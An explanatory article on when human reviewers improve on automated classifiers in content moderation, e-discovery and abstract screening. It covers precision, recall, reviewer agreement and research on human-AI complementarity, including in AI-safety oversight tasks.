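# When human reviewers add value beyond automated classifiers in content moderation and document review

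## What do human reviewers do in a review pipeline, and what counts as adding value?

Content moderation means enforcing a platform's rules on what its users post. The platform leaves each post up, takes it down or limits who can see it. In law, document review means searching a party's emails, messages and files for the documents it must hand to the other side in a lawsuit, which lawyers call responsive documents. Both jobs sort a very large number of items into those being sought (rule-breaking posts or responsive documents) and the rest.

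Platforms and law firms have more posts and documents than people can read, so they run classifiers over them. A classifier is a model, now often a language model with written instructions, that assigns each item a label and usually a score. They also pay human reviewers to label some of the items by hand. Research teams that screen thousands of abstracts for a literature survey often work this way too. Reviewers' contribution depends heavily on where in the pipeline they work.

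### The path of a post

TikTok's software checks uploaded videos before anyone can watch them, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. The software examines keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. If it finds nothing, the video appears. If it finds a possible violation with high confidence, as is often the case with nudity, it removes the video at once. If confidence is lower, a moderator watches the video and either removes or releases it.

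A classifier's confidence is a score that rises with the estimated chance that an item belongs to the sought class. A threshold is the score at which the treatment of the item changes. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, a commercial classifier returns 128 scores for each image, and a rule engine compares 16 of them with fixed thresholds to produce labels. Bluesky's labels include "needs-review".

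A language model can also supply the score. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that detects low-quality content using a model that reads pictures and text together. The score is the weight the model puts on the answer "yes", divided by the combined weight of "yes" and "no". Items below a threshold pass automatically, though people audit a sample of them, and items at or above it go to a person. The operators set the threshold to keep the share of bad items that slip through within a target. Other pipelines have two thresholds. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design in which the software accepts items at one end of the scale and rejects those at the other, while people decide the uncertain items in between.

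Moderators may review a TikTok video after it is published if users report it or if it gathers so many views that TikTok's systems send it for another look. If TikTok removes the video, its creator can appeal, and a moderator decides whether to restore it. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that each reviewer works through a queue and can pass hard cases to specialists. Meta's reviewers also label which policy a post breaks, and according to *How technology helps prioritize review*, those labels become training data for the classifiers, so a decision on one post also affects how later posts are scored.

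The division of labour between people and AI systems is changing. Meta (2026) announced in March that newer AI systems would take over much repetitive review once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. People would still train and evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts were disabled.

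### The path of a legal document

In a lawsuit, an email may first go through a keyword search, which discards every document without certain terms. The next step is usually some form of technology-assisted review (TAR), in which a classifier learns from reviewers' labels and then ranks or labels the remaining documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020) describe two uses of TAR in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*.

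In the more common workflow, the lawyers want a person to read every document before they hand it over. They give the algorithm one or more responsive documents to start with, and it scores the rest. Reviewers read some of the top-scoring documents and mark each as responsive or not. The algorithm learns from the marks and re-scores the remaining documents, and the cycle repeats until the top-scoring documents include hardly any responsive ones and nothing new or important. Each mark both trains the algorithm and decides what happens to the document. As they read, the reviewers also look for confidential documents and for privileged ones, which the party may lawfully withhold.

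In the other use, reviewers label a limited training set, typically several thousand documents, and the classifier labels the rest with no further human review. Either way, Grossman and Cormack recommend a final check of separate samples from the documents that reviewers accepted, those they rejected, those the classifier set aside and those the keyword search discarded.

With generative AI, people no longer even need to label documents to train the model. According to *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, lawyers write instructions much like the protocol they would give to human reviewers, and the model returns a relevance score for each document. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a class action in California, LinkedIn disclosed in May 2026 that it would use this method. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), LinkedIn first applied 25 search strings, then let the software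 make the final decisions on responsiveness, and had people check samples from each category. In litigation, the closest equivalent to a user's appeal is a motion by the other side. The plaintiffs filed three, none of which challenged the use of the software itself, and the court denied them all.

### What a check on flagged items changes

To measure whether human reviewers add value, evaluators need a reference label, which is the label they treat as correct, usually an expert's. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts that specialists label and adjudicate. Pinterest measures both its human teams and its language models against this set. Experts disagree with one another, so reference labels are less reliable than the name suggests.

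The two most important measures are precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, and recall, the share of all items in that class that the process found. Interpreting them requires knowing the prevalence, the share of the whole collection that belongs to the class (lawyers call this "richness").

Take 100,000 posts of which 1%, or 1,000, break the rules. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,000. That makes 900 true flags and 1,980 false ones, so precision is 900 out of 2,880, or 31%. The low figure comes from prevalence more than from any great weakness in the classifier. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and a false-flag rate *f*,

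precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a test set that is half violations, the same classifier would have a precision of 98%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of violations than the platform does. For example, the golden set that Tian and colleagues describe for adult content balances positive and negative examples. Plain accuracy is also misleading, because removing nothing would produce only 1,000 errors in this example, compared with the classifier's 2,080.

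Suppose a reviewer checks the 2,880 flagged posts and correctly judges 95% of the true flags and 95% of the false ones. The reviewer upholds 855 of the 900 true flags and mistakenly restores the other 45 posts. The reviewer also mistakenly upholds 99 of the 1,980 false flags. Precision rises to about 90%, and recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. For comparison, the table also shows results for the same reviewer reading all 100,000 posts without a classifier.

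| | Classifier alone | Reviewer checks the flags | Reviewer reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 900 | 855 | 950 |
| Harmless posts removed | 1,980 | 99 | 4,950 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 145 | 50 |
| Precision | 31% | 90% | 16% |
| Recall | 90% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Total errors | 2,080 | 244 | 5,000 |
| Posts a person reads | 0 | 2,880 | 100,000 |

Recall falls because the reviewer sees only the items the classifier flagged, and so can remove flags but not add them. The 100 violations the classifier missed never reach the reviewer, and each real violation the reviewer wrongly clears adds to that number. Final recall is therefore 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise it above 90%. Grossman and Cormack apply the same rule to lawsuits. A classifier with 85% recall followed by reviewers with 85% recall gives 72% overall, and adding a keyword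 search with 85% recall before both lowers it to 61%.

The effect can be much larger in practice. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a case study by the law firm Redgrave on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry. A machine-learning tool had selected 34,409 of them, and junior contract lawyers had then coded each one. Measured against an expert's labels for a random sample of 1,000, the tool's selection contained 97.2% of the responsive documents, but the set the lawyers kept contained only 64%. Precision rose from roughly 9% (calculated here from the sample) to 39%. Some of the lost recall reflects the lawyers and the expert having different ideas of what counted as responsive, rather than carelessness. But when reviewers check only flagged documents, rejecting any that the expert would call responsive lowers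 recall, whatever the reason.

Reviewers can catch violations the classifier missed only if they see items it did not flag. Random sampling finds few of these violations. In the example, 97,120 unflagged posts contain 100 violations, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find about one. The sample is still worth taking, because without it nobody would know how many violations the classifier misses. User reports and a second, lower threshold can find violations more efficiently, since they select items that are more likely to be violations. Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, because users have little reason to appeal against a post that stayed up.

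The example favors the reviewer by assuming 95% accuracy on both flagged and unflagged posts, as if the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the classifier's. Harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags may well be the kind that people also misjudge, in which case the reviewer would clear fewer than 1,881 of the 1,980 false flags.

### Augmentation and complementarity

Whether the reviewer in the example added value depends on the comparison. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines the options with four symbols: *X* is the truth, *H* the person's own judgment, *A* the algorithm's and *F* the final decision. Human augmentation, called augmentation from here on, means that the final decision is more likely to be correct than the person's own judgment, or Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*). The person's involvement improves on the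 algorithm alone if Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*). Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, requires both, so the pair must be more accurate than the better of the two working alone.

The checked pipeline in the table achieves complementarity when measured by total errors, with 244 against 2,080 and 5,000, but it has the lowest recall of the three. A claim of complementarity therefore means little unless the reader knows the measure. In the example, a post is removed only if both the classifier and the person flag it. Campagner and colleagues also examine this rule, and note that it may be more accurate than the person alone when prevalence is low, because it reduces false alarms.

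Augmentation is a much easier test to pass than complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI's help 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A paper could truthfully report that AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, and a reader might not notice that the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. In an experiment with the same design but using photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is complementarity because the combination beat both.

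Studies often can't compare the human-AI combination with the better of the person or the AI alone, because they never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the combination beat the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in that subset the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The earlier meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. These are averages over very varied tasks, and the few experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual in other ways, so they don't establish how well human review works in any one moderation queue. They do give readers a good reason to check whether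 a study tested the AI alone when it reports that people did better with AI.

A platform that already runs a classifier most needs the missing column, which would show how the classifier performs alone. In practice, the platform is choosing between paying reviewers and letting the classifier decide. Evidence that reviewers work better with the software than without it doesn't help with that choice.

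The value of human review depends on cost, speed, the harm each kind of error does, and legal requirements, as well as accuracy. Cost rises with the number of items people read, so *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Liu and Lin, 2021) proposes scoring the moderators and the model as one system under a fixed limit on human review. Speed matters because a post does harm while people can see it. TikTok reports that over 96% of what its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. The check in the example spares 1,881 harmless posts but lets 45 violations back up, which is worthwhile unless one missed violation does more harm than about 42 wrongful removals. Where the law requires a human decision, a person must stay in the pipeline regardless of how the pipeline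 performs on these measures.

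## How accurate and consistent are human reviewers on their own?

The reviewer in the worked example above judged 95% of posts correctly. Real reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure because one person's label can usually be checked only against another person's. Much of the evidence is therefore about how much reviewers agree with each other.

### How often reviewers agree

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 documents. Each marks 10 as responsive, and 6 documents are on both lists. Fourteen are on at least one list, so the overlap is 6 out of 14, or 0.43. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of marked documents,

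overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Statisticians call this measure of overlap the Jaccard index. It ignores the 86 documents that neither lawyer marked. Percentage agreement counts them, so it is higher, at 92% for the same two lawyers. Overlap is also lower than precision and recall, which are both 60% for the second lawyer if an evaluator treats the first lawyer's list as correct.

The contract lawyers and the expert in the Redgrave case had an overlap of 0.32. Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the case in 2026 and also collected figures from three earlier studies.

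| Who judged | Material | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers and re-review Team A | Merger documents | 0.163 |
| Original lawyers and re-review Team B | Merger documents | 0.158 |
| Topic's author and first alternate assessor | Search-engine test topics | 0.295 |
| Topic's author and second alternate assessor | Search-engine test topics | 0.350 |
| One archivist, twice | Emails under a legal hold | 0.806 |
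| One archivist, twice | Public records | 0.602 |
| One archivist, twice | Restricted records | 0.642 |

The merger figures come from *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010). When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, 225 lawyers reviewed its documents for the US Justice Department. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers re-read a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original labels. The lawyers had marked 488 of these as responsive. Team A marked 1,209, including only 238 of those 488. Team A agreed with the lawyers on 75.6% of the documents, but a reviewer who marked nothing would have agreed with them on 90.2%.

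Part of the disagreement arose because Team A was much less strict than the lawyers, marking 1,209 documents as responsive to their 488. Even if Team A had marked every document the lawyers did, the overlap would have been only 0.40. The actual overlap was 0.16, so the two groups also disagreed about which documents were most clearly responsive. It is also hard to tell which group to believe. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one legal dataset and found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest.

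The overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350 are full-set estimates that Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012) calculated in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*. Their data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-engine trials sponsored by the US standards institute, rather than from lawsuits. The person who wrote each search topic judged which documents were relevant, and two other assessors then judged a sample again. Within the sample, the overlaps were higher, at 0.42 and 0.49, because it contained about 91% of the documents the topic writer had accepted but only 14% of those the topic writer had rejected. It therefore left out most of the documents that only the other assessor would have marked relevant.

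Rarity has a similar effect. Two reviewers who each judge 95% of items correctly, and whose errors are unrelated, would have an overlap of 0.49 if 10% of the items belonged to the class they were looking for, but only 0.11 if 1% did. A low overlap on rare items therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless, and overlaps from collections with different prevalence aren't directly comparable.

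The archivist, Roger Christman, had sorted 401,960 emails from the administration of Tim Kaine, a former governor of Virginia. More than two years later, for *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), he judged a sample of 2,798 again without his earlier labels. He was most consistent about which emails fell under a legal hold concerning the Virginia Tech shooting. He contradicted himself on 901 emails, and after judging those a third time he remarked that it had been "a challenging review", which suggests that many were hard cases. If an expert disagrees with himself this often, some disagreement between colleagues would remain even if they all understood the rules the same way.

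Barnoy's study of comments on OpenWeb, a commenting platform, compared professional moderators with the platform's software and its users. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content*, 863 users made 8,588 decisions about real comments and chose to leave roughly two-thirds of them online. The professionals were stricter, and the users' decisions were closer to the software's than to the professionals'. The professionals and the software disagreed mostly on particular categories, especially hate speech. These results compare groups, so they don't measure how often two professional moderators would give the same comment the same label.

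### Errors in abstract screening

A systematic review surveys all the studies that meet set criteria. Two people usually screen each abstract, and reviewers later read the full paper to decide whether it belongs, so researchers can check the first decisions against a better-informed one. In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) checked 278,934 decisions from 25 reviews this way, counting a decision as an error if it didn't match the final list of included studies. The average error rate was 10.76%, ranging from 5.8% to 21.1% across clinical areas.

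Most of these errors were abstracts that a reviewer let through and the full paper ruled out. These mistakes add reading time but lose no evidence. The final lists contained 5.48% of the papers, and at least one of the two reviewers must have passed each of those. Wrongful exclusions can therefore make up at most half of 5.48%, or 2.74 of the 10.76 percentage points. On these averages, at least 74% of the errors were wrongful inclusions. The study could not count papers that both reviewers wrongly rejected, because nobody looked at them again.

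A randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues directly measured how many relevant studies screeners missed. Single screeners missed 13% on average and pairs missed 3%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. If two screeners' errors were unrelated and either could keep an abstract, pairs would miss 13% of 13%, or just under 2%, which is within the trial's margin of error.

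The share of studies that single reviewers miss varies widely between screenings. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* gathered 23 screenings by single reviewers from four evaluations. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. Whether these misses matter depends on which studies are missed. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* reports that one evaluation found single screening substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 screenings, while another found no change.

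### Slips, unclear rules and differences of value

Reviewers disagree for at least three reasons. One of them may overlook something the rule plainly covers. The rule may be unclear. Or reviewers may read the item and the rule the same way but differ about how much harm or risk justifies acting on it.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, examined how many disagreements are reviewer mistakes. They used mock lawsuits from TREC's 2009 trials, in which law students and contract lawyers had labelled the documents. Competing teams could appeal against labels they thought wrong, and a senior lawyer overturned 89% of the labels appealed. Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of the overturned labels and judged nearly 90% to be clear errors and only about 5% arguable, though they had expected mostly borderline cases. For example, a contract lawyer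 had marked an email as not relevant even though its author planned to be "shredding" until 11am and the request covered document shredding.

Webber and colleagues object that the teams appealed only labels they considered plainly wrong, so the sample was bound to be full of clear errors. Disagreements that nobody appealed may include fewer of them. Grossman, who had been one of the senior lawyers, also re-judged ten difficult documents and contradicted her earlier rulings on three.

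A second or third opinion works well against slips, because careful people seldom make the same one. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if a confusing rule leads each of them to misjudge a certain kind of post 60% of the time, the majority gets that kind of post wrong about 65% of the time. According to Cormack and Grossman, voting helps only if each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong about an item, regardless of how the others answered.

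A tie-breaker made little difference in the Verizon re-review. A senior Verizon litigator settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed, siding with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691. The settled labels had an overlap of 0.18 with the original lawyers' labels, only slightly higher than either team's own overlap with them.

Voting also requires many more labels. If the first two reviewers disagree on a fraction *d* of *N* items, voting adds (1 + *d*)*N* labels to the original *N*. For 100,000 posts and 10% disagreement, that is 110,000 more labels. Where one kind of error does more harm, two reviewers may be enough if the decision rule favors avoiding that error. The reviews that Wang and colleagues studied kept an abstract if either reviewer wanted it, which meant more reading but fewer wrongly discarded abstracts. Cochrane, which publishes guidance on medical evidence reviews,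 considers two screeners ideal for abstracts but accepts one if necessary, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. It treats two as essential for the decision on the full paper.

When rules are unclear, longer instructions may not make reviewers more consistent. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) had two high-school students label documents, some from a one-sentence request and others from five pages of criteria and examples. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree on everything. Kappa was 0.52 with the short instructions and 0.53 with the long ones. After the students went over their labels together, kappa rose to at least 0.95, but their agreement with the official labels, which reflected the judgment of the senior lawyer whose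 rule they were applying, reached only about 0.67.

Two students and one request are thin evidence against detailed guidance in general. Some rules are easier to apply than others. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* describes a method that lets one screener reject an abstract on objective grounds or for failing several criteria at once. The method kept 98% to 100% of eligible studies.

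Adding reviewers or clarifying the wording can't settle disagreements about values. Barnoy's users often agreed that a comment was objectionable but didn't think it harmful enough to remove. A vote would only show how many held each view, and other users might vote differently. Lawyers also set different thresholds for what to hand over, depending on the opponent and the risks of handing over too much or too little, as Roitblat and colleagues point out. Someone with authority has to choose, either whoever writes the platform's policy or, in a lawsuit, the senior lawyer who answers to the court. Webber therefore argues that a junior reviewer who departs from the senior lawyer's view has made an error, not just expressed another opinion. This gives evaluators a standard for scoring reviewers, though people outside the firm or platform may still disagree with it.

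### How fallible labels distort a classifier's score

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that if one person supplies the reference labels, a perfect score means the classifier matched that person's judgments. A classifier can't reproduce the person's random errors, so even a flawless one scores lower because of them. If the person's errors are systematic, a classifier that makes the same errors can outscore one that is right more often.

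The distortion is greatest when the items being sought are rare. For example, a collection of 10,000 documents might contain 100 responsive ones. If the person who makes the reference labels finds 70 of those and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 (99 documents), the labels count 169 documents as responsive. A perfect classifier would mark exactly the 100 responsive documents, but measured against these labels, its recall would be 41% (70 of 169) and its precision 70% (70 of 100).

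Cormack and Grossman report a similar case from TREC 2009, where the estimated recall of the best entries on four topics rose from under 20% to about 80% after the appeals. Only the reference labels had changed. Cormack and Grossman think ordinary error rates are enough to explain the low first estimates, given how many irrelevant documents the assessors had to read, though others blamed biased assessors.

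The choice of reference labels also affects whether people or software can score higher. If the reviewers' own labels are the reference, the reviewers score 100% by definition and the classifier can at best tie. If a separate expert supplies the labels, each side's score depends partly on how similar its judgments are to that expert's, which is one of Cormack and Grossman's objections to the headline results from the Redgrave case. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, human reviewers disagreed on 22 of 160 abstracts, and the evaluators treated a third person's decision as correct. The AI tool made 6 of its 29 errors on those 22 abstracts, and a different tie-breaker might have counted some of those 6 as correct.

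The overlap between two people's decisions on the same material is a useful benchmark for a classifier. If a classifier overlaps with an expert as much as a second expert does, its remaining "errors" may be no worse than a colleague's disagreements. Published results seldom allow this comparison. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers on language models that screen research literature. Only seven gave complete counts of right and wrong answers, and four more gave enough detail to reconstruct them.

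People usually defend noisy labels by saying they can still show which of two systems is better. Voorhees (2000) ranked search systems using different assessors' labels, and the rankings had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.938, according to Webber and colleagues. Tau is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 97% of pairs kept their order. This makes sense if the assessors' errors are unrelated to the differences between the systems, because such errors lower every system's score by a similar amount.

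A law firm that must defend the share of responsive documents it found needs an absolute figure as well as a stable ranking, and so does a platform deciding whether a classifier is accurate enough to run alone. Rankings can also be wrong when errors in the reference labels favour one of the systems or reviewers being compared. An assessor who only looks for keywords, for example, will favour a system that does the same. In TREC's legal trials, where people had helped to produce the results, correcting the reference labels changed the relative scores considerably. Comparisons between reviewers and classifiers carry the same risk, because the reviewers may share training, instructions and blind spots with the person who wrote the reference labels.

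## When can a person and a classifier together beat the better of the two?

Suppose a classifier and a reviewer each judge 80% of posts correctly. If both misjudge the same 20%, comparing their answers won't correct any errors. If they never misjudge the same post, at least one of them is right about every post. The possible gain depends on how much their errors overlap, which the two accuracy figures don't show.

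### Opportunity and risk

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The researchers recruited 416 people online and used the most common answer among three of them as the human answer. Two commercial language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions separately. For people and Sonnet, the results were:

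| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because on those questions the human answer would correct the machine's. They call the 15.5% the risk, because there the human answer would replace a correct one:

opportunity = Pr(person right, machine wrong)

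risk = Pr(person wrong, machine right).

A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the machine had it. Its accuracy would be the machine's 65.3% plus the opportunity, the 12.7% of cases where only the person was right, for a total of 78.0%. Adding the risk, the 15.5% of cases where only the machine was right, to the person's 62.5% gives the same total. The chooser's gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. When Gemini replaced Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2%, the risk was 14.2% and the perfect chooser's accuracy was 76.6%.

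On a yes/no question, exactly one party is right whenever the two disagree, so opportunity and risk add up to the rate of disagreement. The difference between them is the difference in accuracy. It follows that

gain of a perfect chooser = (rate of disagreement − gap in accuracy) / 2.

If a reviewer is right 95% of the time, a classifier is right 90% of the time, and they disagree on 9% of posts, even picking the correct answer in every disagreement would raise accuracy only 2 points above the reviewer's. A platform can count disagreements without reference labels. If the disagreement rate is barely larger than the gap in accuracy, no rule for choosing between the two answers can help much.

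Real rules for choosing which items a person reviews make mistakes, but a rule still improves on the classifier alone as long as the items it selects contain more opportunity than risk. In the worked example of 100,000 posts, the reviewer was right 95% of the time and would have made 5,000 errors alone, against the classifier's 2,080. On the 2,880 flagged posts, though, the reviewer corrected 1,881 errors and introduced 45. On the other 97,120, the reviewer would have corrected 95 and introduced 4,851. Reviewing only the flagged posts captured 95% of the opportunity and about 1% of the risk, so a reviewer who was less accurate overall still improved on the classifier. The flags in that example conveniently separated opportunity from risk, but the rules that Shi and colleagues tested captured little of the available gain.

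### Why shared errors shrink the gain

If the people's errors in the table had been unrelated to Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on 37.5% × 34.7%, or 13.0%, of questions. They were both wrong on 22.0%. Shi and colleagues call the difference the excess joint error:

excess joint error = Pr(both wrong) − Pr(person wrong) × Pr(machine wrong).

Each point of excess overlap in errors lowers both opportunity and risk by one point. If the errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 21.7% and the perfect chooser would have scored 87.0%. The 9-point excess lowered these to 12.7% and 78.0%, even though neither party's accuracy changed. Some overlap is normal because garbled or ambiguous items are hard for anyone.

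A model may still gain more from being paired with people than with another model. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, the correlation between people's right and wrong answers and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People scored 64.6%, Gemini 64.9% and Sonnet 67.0%. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either member of a pair gave it, Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9%, and Sonnet and people 79.1%. Adding Gemini to Sonnet could therefore have improved the score by up to 7.9 points, and adding people by up to 12.1, although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini. A platform would have to weigh the extra 4.2 points of possible improvement against the cost of asking three people each question.

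Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a mixed pair should win. Their experiment used 4,800 images with added visual noise, which people and several image classifiers had to label. They assumed that each party has an internal score for every possible label, and that the score for the right label tends to be higher. A party's strength, *s*, is how far the right label stands out from the noise. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in the person's scores and the noise in the machine's, the strength of the best possible combination is given by

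*s*² (pair) = (*s*²(person) + *s*²(machine) − 2ρ *s*(person) *s*(machine)) / (1 − ρ²).

In this model, a correctly weighted pair is never weaker than its better member, because a partner who adds nothing can be given zero weight. Steyvers and colleagues tested instead whether a person and a machine do better than both two people and two machines. If people and machines are equally strong, the mixed pair does better when its members' scores are less correlated than those of two people or two machines. In the image experiment, the correlation was about 0.4 for mixed pairs, about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. These figures describe underlying scores, so they aren't comparable with the 0.41 and 0.60 above, which describe right and wrong answers.

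The weaker party must not be too far behind the stronger one. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this with correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With those values, the formula implies that a person with at least about 72% of a machine's strength is a better partner for it than a second machine. A machine needs about 79% of a person's strength to be a better partner than a second person. AlexNet, the weakest classifier they discuss, sometimes fell short of this, and two people then did better than a person with AlexNet.

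The theory assumes that someone knows the correlation and the strengths, and weights the answers accordingly. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to people and language models, and estimates these quantities from past cases with known answers. A moderator who glances at a score and then decides is combining the two judgments much less exactly.

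### How much of the opportunity is usable?

Flipping a coin would also create opportunity. On yes/no questions, a coin would be right on half of the machine's errors. Paired with a machine that is right 65.3% of the time, it would create an opportunity of 17.4%, and a perfect chooser between the two would score 82.7%, higher than the 78.0% for Sonnet and people. Nobody could achieve this gain, because nothing about the coin shows when it is right. People who guess on hard questions inflate the opportunity in the same way.

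Guessing probably accounts for part of the result. The table gives scores on the held-out questions for five of the eight datasets.

| Task | People | Sonnet | Perfect chooser | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 17.0 |
| Spotting deceptive messages | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 14.6 |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 10.9 |
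| Bias and fairness | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 6.9 |
| Refusing unsafe robot instructions | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 3.6 |

The two largest gains came from tasks with two possible answers on which people did worse than chance. On bias and fairness, Sonnet was so far ahead that people had little to add, though there were only 58 questions. The gain was smallest on the robot instructions because people were most accurate there, which left Sonnet few mistakes to correct.

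Some of the disagreements were far too lopsided to be explained by guessing. In one group of robot instructions, people refused 63 tasks that Sonnet accepted, and they were right about 48 of them. Sonnet refused only three tasks that people accepted. In a set of messages about insider trading, Sonnet called 35 messages deceptive that people judged honest, and people were right about 31. A designer can use patterns like these because they depend on who gave which answer, which can be seen without knowing the right one. Refusing whenever either party refused would have corrected 48 of Sonnet's errors on the robot tasks and added 15 new ones.

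Whether a rule like this helps depends on how common unsafe tasks are. People refused more often than Sonnet, which helped because the test contained many unsafe tasks. Where unsafe tasks are rare, the same strictness could make results worse.

Shi and colleagues' choice of datasets also enlarged the opportunity. They considered more than forty and required that a screening model score below 70%, rejecting two datasets on which it scored 95.8% and 96%. Opportunity can't exceed the machine's error rate, so it could have been at most about 4% on those two. This selection was sensible for studying how to combine answers, but it means we can't use the 12.7% to estimate what people would add to a classifier that is already accurate on a platform's usual posts.

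The raters were also online workers with little or no training in the tasks, and trained moderators or lawyers might correct more of a model's errors. However, the human answers came from committees, while most review queues give each item to one person. On cultural knowledge, committees were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% for single raters.

Wrong reference labels can also make it look as if a person could improve on the machine. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate. If the label is wrong, the machine is right and a person makes the same mistake as the label, the person's answer is counted as a useful correction. The researchers found a few doubtful labels, including one that required a robot to refuse to slice a potato "without guidance". In the task about chatbot replies, raters didn't see the earlier conversation that the original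 user had seen, so some of their "errors" may only reflect missing context.

### What earlier experiments found

Opportunity limits how much a pair can gain, and experiments show how close actual pairs come to that limit. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. As noted earlier, pairs outperformed people alone by 0.64 on average but fell short of the better party by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). These figures are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

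*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) points out that many experiments paired people with a more accurate AI, so people could do better than they would alone just by following it every time.

Results against the better party depended on which party that was:

| Better party alone | Effects measured | Combination against people alone | Combination against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
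| People | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. That may be true, but the results in the table also have a simpler explanation. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. When people were better than the AI, any improvement on their own performance counted as beating both. When the AI was better, people had to improve by more than roughly 1.3 standard deviations to beat it, and they improved by only 0.74. People gained from the AI in both groups, so the losses don't show that they used its advice less well when it was better than they were.

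For moderation and document review, the most relevant subset is probably the 132 effects from tasks with two possible answers. In those tasks, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two by 0.53. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, though.

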